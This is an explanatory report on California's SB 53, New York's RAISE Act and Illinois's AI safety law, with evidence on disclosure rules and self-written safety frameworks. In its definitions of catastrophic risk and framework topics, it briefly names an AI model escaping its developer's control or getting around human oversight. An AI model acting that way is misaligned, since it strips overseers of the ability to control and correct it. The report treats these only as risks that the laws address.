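# How strongly transparency and disclosure duties constrain frontier AI developers

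## What do these laws require, and of whom?

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027, though the heaviest Illinois duties do not apply until 2028. All three laws work mainly through disclosure. The largest AI companies must publish a document describing how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws requires official approval before a model's release or sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

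### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024), which would have regulated what developers did as well as what they published. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took 10^26 computing operations. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the main duties. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30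 percent for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to a test based on size and cost because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether it was deployed in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

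He gave that task to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but set out eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify".

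*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of labour that the phrase stands for. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and the technology changes so fast that a detailed rule may prove wrong soon after a legislature adopts it. Waiting for better evidence, however, leaves the public unprotected. So the state lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The disclosures then provide evidence for later rules. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of consumer products and the energy industry to argue that a policy which relies on industry's expertise also needs independent ways to verify its safety claims.

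Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report in July 2025. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a way to write into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made, so that every leading developer would face the same rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill left out most of what had made SB 1047 contentious, including the mandatory shutdown capability, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

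Legislators weakened the bill further in the last weeks. The Assembly committee recorded that, to address opponents' concerns, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors but kept it for employees, and they made companies' assessments of the risk from models used internally confidential filings instead of public ones. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

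The audits were the most direct check in the bill, and their removal is reflected in the statute's opening findings, several of which repeat the report's principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency. The matching finding in SB 53 omits third-party evaluations but keeps the other two.

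The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. In the signing announcement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the act "moves us towards" the principles of their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

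### Whom SB 53 covers

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for sorting models by size. SB 53 also does this, at the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and the main change is that it demands much less. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training on top of an earlier model counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

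A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An AI laboratory with little income therefore counts as large if a parent company with enough revenue controls it, and the revenue need not come from AI. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

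The duties concern what the statute calls catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, nor does a fall in the value of a company's shares. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes a chatbot that harms many users separately.

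### What every frontier developer owes

A frontier developer below the revenue line has fairly light duties. It must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version contains seven items, none of them about risk: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The company may put these in its system card, the longer account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards that leading developers already publish. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a model kept inside the company requires no report.

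The same company must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The statute lists four kinds of incident, three of which require harm to have already happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public instead gets an anonymised, aggregated summary, which the Office must produce each year from 1 January 2027. If the federal government adopts equivalent reporting rules, the Office may let companies follow those instead of California's.

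No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement, in a statutory document or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

The whistleblower rules also bind every frontier developer. They protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not prevent these employees from warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the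 punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and can award legal fees.

Staff outside that narrow group rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects people who report violations of law. A product engineer who reports something dangerous but lawful therefore has less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

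### What large frontier developers owe in addition

The central duty applies only to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". In this document, the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. Four concern testing and release: the thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies in response, the review of both before the company releases the model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of outside assessors. Three concern security and operations: how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents,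 and how it manages risk from its own use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The other three concern the framework itself: how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices, when the company will revise it, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry it out.

SB 53 specifies these topics but lets the company decide how to address them. The Assembly committee wrote that the act "does not prescribe any particular standards"; developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For example, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the act does not require it to hire one unless its own framework promises that it will. Breaking that promise would violate state law. Such commitments are self-written rules, meaning that the developer chooses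 their content and the law then requires it to keep them.

The company can also rewrite its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a change can take effect before the public learns of it. The change does not have to make the framework stricter, and the statute does not require anyone outside the company to agree to it.

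In addition to the seven basic items, a large frontier developer's transparency report for each new frontier model must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow the framework for that model. Readers can use these summaries to compare the company's promises with its own account of what it did.

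A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, and they stay confidential.

The last two duties are smaller. A large frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is implementing or complying with its framework, subject to the same good-faith defence. It must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. Anyone who raises a concern gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any officer or director accused in them.

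### Redactions and penalties

Any developer may black out parts of its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives no agency an express right to inspect the full version.

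Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the act. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. They apply to a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act sets no rule for counting violations when a failure lasts for months, so the maximum total penalty is uncertain.

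The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report, or hides an incident, breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this clause. Its employees can still sue over retaliation, and the act preserves remedies under other laws.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that repeal the act's main provisions and replace them with ones that closely resemble SB 53.

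The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Both states require frameworks and transparency reports to cover the same topics, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, called these requirements identical. But California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" the topics, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This difference could matter because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to recognise equivalent federal reporting schemes.

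New York is stricter than California on several other points. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large frontier developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. It must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact people, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's running costs. Without a current statement it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement is closer to a registration than a licence, since it identifies the company and doesn't cover the safety of its models.

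In return, New York gave up several provisions of the 2025 bill and its earlier drafts:

- **Access to full documents.** The original act would have let the Attorney General read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act has no such right.
- **Incidents without injury.** The National Law Review listed the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorised use of a model as reportable events. Under the amended definition, stolen weights count only if someone dies or suffers injury, or if the theft leads to a catastrophe.
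- **Protection for employees.** The same account described a ban on retaliation against staff who warn of serious risks. The amended act has no whistleblower section.
- **Misleading omissions.** The 2025 bill barred developers from knowingly leaving out material facts in their safety documents as well as from misstating them, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an explainer on the original bill. The amended act bars false or misleading statements and does not mention omissions, though it no longer requires proof that the company knew.

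In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that included annual third-party audits. Of the two states, only Illinois enacted the audit requirement.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the act follows California's and New York's laws. It has the same thresholds and ten framework topics, along with New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. It also has whistleblower protections like California's, and a disclosure statement and fee like New York's, with yearly renewal.

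Under a new audit requirement, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to examine whether it has met the act's duties on frameworks and transparency. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

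One of those duties is to comply with the framework, so the auditor will check whether a company followed the rules it wrote for itself. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether those rules were good.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
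| Large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in revenue the year before, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
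| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General for incidents |
| Body that sues for these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

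Lawyers disagree about whether the three acts together form a national standard or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called them a de facto national standard, because developers will run their models in all three states anyway. Levi and colleagues saw an emerging patchwork. National standard is the better description of the rules for published documents, since one framework and one transparency report per model should meet most of the requirements in every state. The filing rules are closer to a patchwork, with three sets of officials, two deadlines and, in New York and Illinois, separate statements and fees.

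### Two claims about disclosure

Supporters of these laws say that disclosure brings accountability while doing little to entrench the leading companies. A rule entrenches established firms when it strengthens them by costing smaller or newer rivals proportionally more. The obvious argument for the supporters' view is that the laws' thresholds limit which developers are covered. SB 53's findings state an aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and Wiener stressed that the bill applied only to a few well-resourced developers. The duties also seem to add little burden for those developers, because the findings acknowledge that the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

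If a company writes its own rules, and had mostly written them before the law arrived, a duty to follow them may change little. Critics say such a duty binds weakly, and even more weakly without verification, meaning a check by someone other than the developer that its disclosures are true. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act holds companies to their own commitments but offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

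## How can a duty to publish change what a company does?

For decades, governments have required companies to publish facts about their products, pollution and safety plans, and researchers have measured the effects. Their results suggest that publication can improve companies' conduct, though sometimes for reasons legislators did not have in mind.

### Four routes from a report to a change in conduct

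Legislators most often count on the people who read a disclosure to put pressure on the company. The company publishes something unflattering, customers buy elsewhere, investors sell or employees leave, and managers fix the problem to stop the losses. For this to work, readers must understand the information and have some way to act on it, and the losses must be large enough for managers to respond. If the only hospital in town publishes a high infection rate, patients may understand the figure but have nowhere else to go.

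Writing a report can also change what a company does, even if nobody reads the report. Someone in the company has to collect figures that nobody had put together before, and a manager who sees them may act on them. This works only if the duty produces information that managers lacked, and if the remedy is cheap or suits the company's own interests.

Officials, unlike customers, can investigate a company, or compare reports from many companies and decide what a later law should require, which was the hope behind California's "trust but verify" approach. They need accurate reports and enough expertise to interpret them.

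Finally, if a company breaks a published promise, a prosecutor can use the promise as evidence in court. The promise must be precise enough for a judge to tell whether the company kept it, and someone outside the company has to learn of the breach. SB 53 directly allows the Attorney General to sue a company that breaks its published framework. General laws against deception may also allow suits over broken promises.

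### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that disclosure can work through customers comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grades in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but the rule let customers see the results at the door.

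*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions across California. It estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than those with a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business, so Jin and Leslie also checked the hospital data. They found that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, which suggested that kitchens were cleaner.

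Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after this finding, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil also used the finding as the model case in *Full Disclosure* (2007), where they argue that "targeted transparency" can work if the information disclosed is simple and reaches people when they are making a choice.

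Ho and colleagues then found that the hospital result did not hold up when they extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before grading began. Cases peaked around 1994 and 1995 and then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed restaurant grading. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

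Ho and colleagues ran the original model as though the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards, and found an effect of about the same size. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the model.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles cases relative to central and northern California, but the decline relative to the rest of Southern California was statistically insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That effect can't account for the whole regional decline, because cases in Orange County were already falling in 1996, two years before the first card.

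Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital data were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors, so the cause of the higher scores is again in doubt. Ho had earlier studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found flaws in how grading worked in practice (*Fudging the Nudge*, 2012). Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project cites grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among New York's inspectors.

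The evidence that customers react is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that when Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A prominent warning produced a further 9 percent fall. Timing also matters, according to Michelle Marcus's research on notices of minor drinking-water violations in North Carolina, as described by The Journalist's Resource. Bottled-water sales rose by 40 percent on average where suppliers told households within a day, and later notices had no effect. Both results fit the conditions that Fung, Graham and Weil set, even though their leading example has lost its main health benefit.

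### Why water suppliers improved

Disclosure seems to have worked well on water suppliers, even though households can't choose another company to supply their taps. The 1996 amendments to the federal Safe Drinking Water Act required every community water system to produce an annual report for its customers, listing any violations of federal quality standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that larger utilities, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

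Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work nationwide. The largest water systems had to mail their reports to customers, medium-sized ones could publish them in a newspaper, and the smallest only had to supply them on request. The researchers matched similar systems with different disclosure duties and compared their health-related violations before and after the law. Disclosure reduced violations by around a third, and the improvement lasted at least four years. The method of delivery made little reliable difference.

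Baker and colleagues then asked why monopolies would respond. They thought that, most likely, utilities learned about their own operations by measuring and reporting, and improved their procedures as a result. They had no data on the procedures, so they reached this explanation by elimination. Lost sales were an unlikely reason, since drinking water is a tiny share of what a utility sells and half of the systems were publicly owned. Political pressure from customers was possible, but the effect did not vary with customers' income, other demographics or political leanings.

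The violation figures also have weaknesses. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health-related violations to the federal database. Utilities may also have chosen when or where to take samples in order to miss contamination. Earlier research had detected this practice, but Baker and colleagues could not test for it nationally. They did check whether utilities had used more disinfectant to kill microbes, which would have increased harmful chemical by-products, and found no sign of it.

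### Reported declines and measured ones

When a company measures its own performance, there is a greater risk that it will improve only on paper. The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires industrial plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. Plants have reported large declines in air emissions since then. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's own pollution monitors, which did not always show similar reductions.

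De Marchi and Hamilton also used Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. If monitor readings follow this pattern and company reports do not, the companies may have guessed or invented some of their figures. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) later applied the law to reports on lead and found signs of greater accuracy. Self-reports can therefore improve, but de Marchi and Hamilton could check them only because the agency had its own monitors.

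### The general case against disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) rejected disclosure mandates altogether. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from payday loans to dog sales, and reviewed studies of whether disclosure improved people's decisions. They concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". For a mandate to work, legislators must choose the right information, companies must assemble and present it properly, and readers must notice, understand and use it while coping with every other disclosure they receive. These steps rarely all succeed. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, added that disclosure "cannot be fixed". The two also argued that it drives out better regulation.

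*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replied that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The water studies support that reply. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is also narrower than their title suggests. They criticise giving standard information to a person who faces an unfamiliar choice, such as a borrower or a patient. SB 53 doesn't depend on chatbot users reading a safety framework before they subscribe. The framework's more likely readers are officials, researchers, journalists and the developer's own staff, who have more time and expertise.

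The warning that disclosure can displace better regulation applies to AI, because legislators may treat a published framework as proof that they have dealt with the risk. In California, though, SB 53 did not displace the stricter SB 1047, which had failed before the legislature turned to disclosure.

### Rules that make firms write their own plans

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own plans as well as disclose information. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. A regulator can tell a factory which equipment to install, or set an emissions limit and let the factory decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the regulator instead requires the factory to analyse its own hazards and write its own rules to control them.

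Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is most justified where officials cannot easily measure the harm, and where firms differ so much or change so fast that no single technical rule suits them. They would count a disclosure law as an "elementary" form of the approach if it is meant to make managers more aware of the harm their firm may cause.

They model the firm's choice in two stages. It first decides whether to pay for planning. Once the plan has shown which safety measures are available and what they would cost, it decides whether to carry them out. Let M be the firm's own net gain from carrying out the plan, and P2 the expected penalty for failing to do so, which depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. The firm will carry out the plan if

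M > −P2.

If a safety measure brings in more than it costs, the firm's own interests are enough to justify it. Otherwise, the expected penalty must exceed the loss. Suppose a measure would cost a frontier developer a net $50 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would not make the measure worthwhile, even if detection were certain. The developer would need to fear many separate violations, lawsuits or serious damage to its reputation.

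A firm that doesn't plan at all faces a separate penalty, P1. But a firm that must carry out whatever it writes down has a reason to look less hard for expensive measures and to leave them out of the plan. Coglianese and Lazer therefore argue that when a firm's interests diverge from the public's in both planning and implementation, officials must be able to judge the quality of the planning as well as the firm's compliance. They think divergence at both stages is probably the most common situation.

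Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to follow or publish their plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said that they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because many of these also saved money. The state partly credited the act for an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions, but the act's contribution is unclear because many other New England states without a comparable programme also had larger falls than the national average. Better evidence comes from *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which compares states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different times and reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases.

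Food safety rules are closer to SB 53, because they require firms to follow their plans. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify the points at which they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, fewer than 1 percent of those it inspected, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. Government inspectors were present at every plant and could judge whether staff followed the plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

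Even so, the department found 10 to 60 percent less *Salmonella* than before, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. The department also tested meat against fixed limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so the firms' plans may not account for the whole reduction.

The Los Angeles case is also weak evidence that such plans work. After the salmonella outbreak, egg producers adopted testing, vaccination and hazard plans of the same type. Ho and colleagues thought this programme had probably played a substantial part in the decline that Jin and Leslie credited to restaurant grades.

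Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that such strategies could help protect the environment but were unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to make them society's main tool for doing so. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, still recommend the approach for AI because they consider fixed rules unrealistic for the technology. They compare it to a leash, which protects other people only while someone holds it firmly. In the food programme, the inspectors' oversight was loose.

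### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI meets Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for this approach fairly well. Officials cannot measure how often a model causes catastrophes before one happens, and a technical rule may soon be out of date. Regulators would also have fewer companies to oversee than they did with food and chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents cover more than 15,000 facilities, while only a few companies are large frontier developers. A small expert staff could read every framework closely, although it would also need access to the evidence behind each one.

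Customers will probably put little pressure on developers to reduce catastrophic risk. A business that buys a model to write software bears little of the risk that someone else will use the same model to make a biological weapon, and changing supplier would hardly make the business safer. By contrast, a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects their own health. Customers may still push for reliability and data security, which affect them directly.

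Developers are also hard to compare, because each chooses its own thresholds and tests and there is no common grade. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that Leslie himself doubted the restaurant lesson would apply to health insurers, because their customers want different things and the insurers might adjust their behaviour to suit the grading criteria. AI developers could do the same with a safety grade.

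Investors have more reason to care, since a disaster could bring lawsuits or a ban. But they can lose no more than they invested, while the harm to the public could be far greater. Employees are the audience best placed to put pressure on a developer, because they understand the documents and the developer would be hurt by losing experienced researchers. They may already know much of what their company publishes, so the main benefit to them is a public commitment that they can hold managers to.

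A duty to publish probably improved drinking water through what utilities learned about themselves, but AI developers may learn less from one. Utilities measured their performance against federal limits, whereas developers set their own. The leading developers were also writing frameworks before SB 53, so they had already done much of the work a company might learn from. The summaries on internal use that they must send the state may show officials existing assessments without prompting new ones. A company that becomes a large frontier developer without having written a framework would probably learn more.

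Officials can learn from incident reports and from differences between frameworks, but they have no equivalent of the pollution monitors that exposed doubtful figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Enforcement in court can work without worried customers or a common grade, but it requires a promise that a court can apply. The Attorney General can check whether a developer kept a commitment to run a named test before every release, but has very little to check if the developer promised only to consider appropriate safeguards.

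## How much can a safety framework bind when the developer writes it?

A court can enforce a promise only if it is fairly precise, but SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and lets the developer decide how precise to be. A developer can meet the threshold requirement by committing to a maximum failure rate on a public test, which anyone can check, or by writing that it will keep risk acceptable. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

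### Why a higher penalty can thin a promise

A simple model shows the incentive. Suppose a developer chooses how strict a promise to make, and call the strictness s, where 0 means no real commitment. Each unit of strictness wins trust from customers, staff and politicians that is worth r to the company. Keeping the promise costs cs²/2, because each further unit is harder than the last. A stricter promise is also easier to break, by mistake or under commercial pressure. Let ks be the chance that the developer breaks the promise and the state proves it, and let F be the penalty. The developer's net gain is

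rs − cs²/2 − ksF,

which is greatest when

s = (r − kF)/c.

The developer therefore makes a weaker promise when the penalty F is larger. Suppose r is 10, c is 1 and k is 0.02, using invented figures in millions of dollars. With no penalty, the developer chooses a strictness of 10, which costs $50 million to keep. A penalty of $1 million lowers the strictness only to 9.98, while a penalty of $100 million lowers it to 8. At $500 million, the developer promises nothing.

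On these figures, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a developer from making a strict promise or to make it keep a costly one. Raising the penalty would improve compliance but weaken the promise, which is the problem Coglianese and Lazer saw in plans that bind the firms that write them. A legal minimum would ease this conflict. If the law required a strictness of at least 9, a developer facing a $100 million penalty would have to promise 9 instead of 8, and the penalty would give it a reason to comply.

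Developers can also lower k by making vague promises, which are harder to enforce and may win nearly as much trust as precise ones. Managers who fear a penalty are therefore likely to make a promise vaguer before they promise less. They have less reason to do this if employees and researchers read the document closely and give no credit for vague wording.

Privacy policies raised the same problem earlier. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has treated them as promises under a general ban on deceptive business practices. In 2014 Snapchat settled a case over its claim that messages disappeared, when recipients could easily save them. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of misleading users about their control over their data, in breach of an earlier settlement. Both companies had made specific claims that investigators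 could check.

Since 2004 California has also required commercial websites that collect personal data to post a privacy policy and follow it, but that law did not limit what data they could collect. Many companies responded with long policies that reserve broad rights, and a company that tells users it may share their data with partners does not violate its policy by sharing it. Enforcing these policies made companies more honest about what they did with data, but it did not let people stop the sale of their data. California gave them that right in a separate law, passed in 2018, that regulated the sale itself.

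### What companies promised before the law

The voluntary safety frameworks that SB 53 built on began as an attempt to make AI companies act on their safety promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled developing the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company had declared it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until particular safeguards were ready, its staff would hurry to build them.

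The practice spread after a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Meta cited those commitments as the basis for its first framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies, including some from smaller or foreign developers such as Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42.

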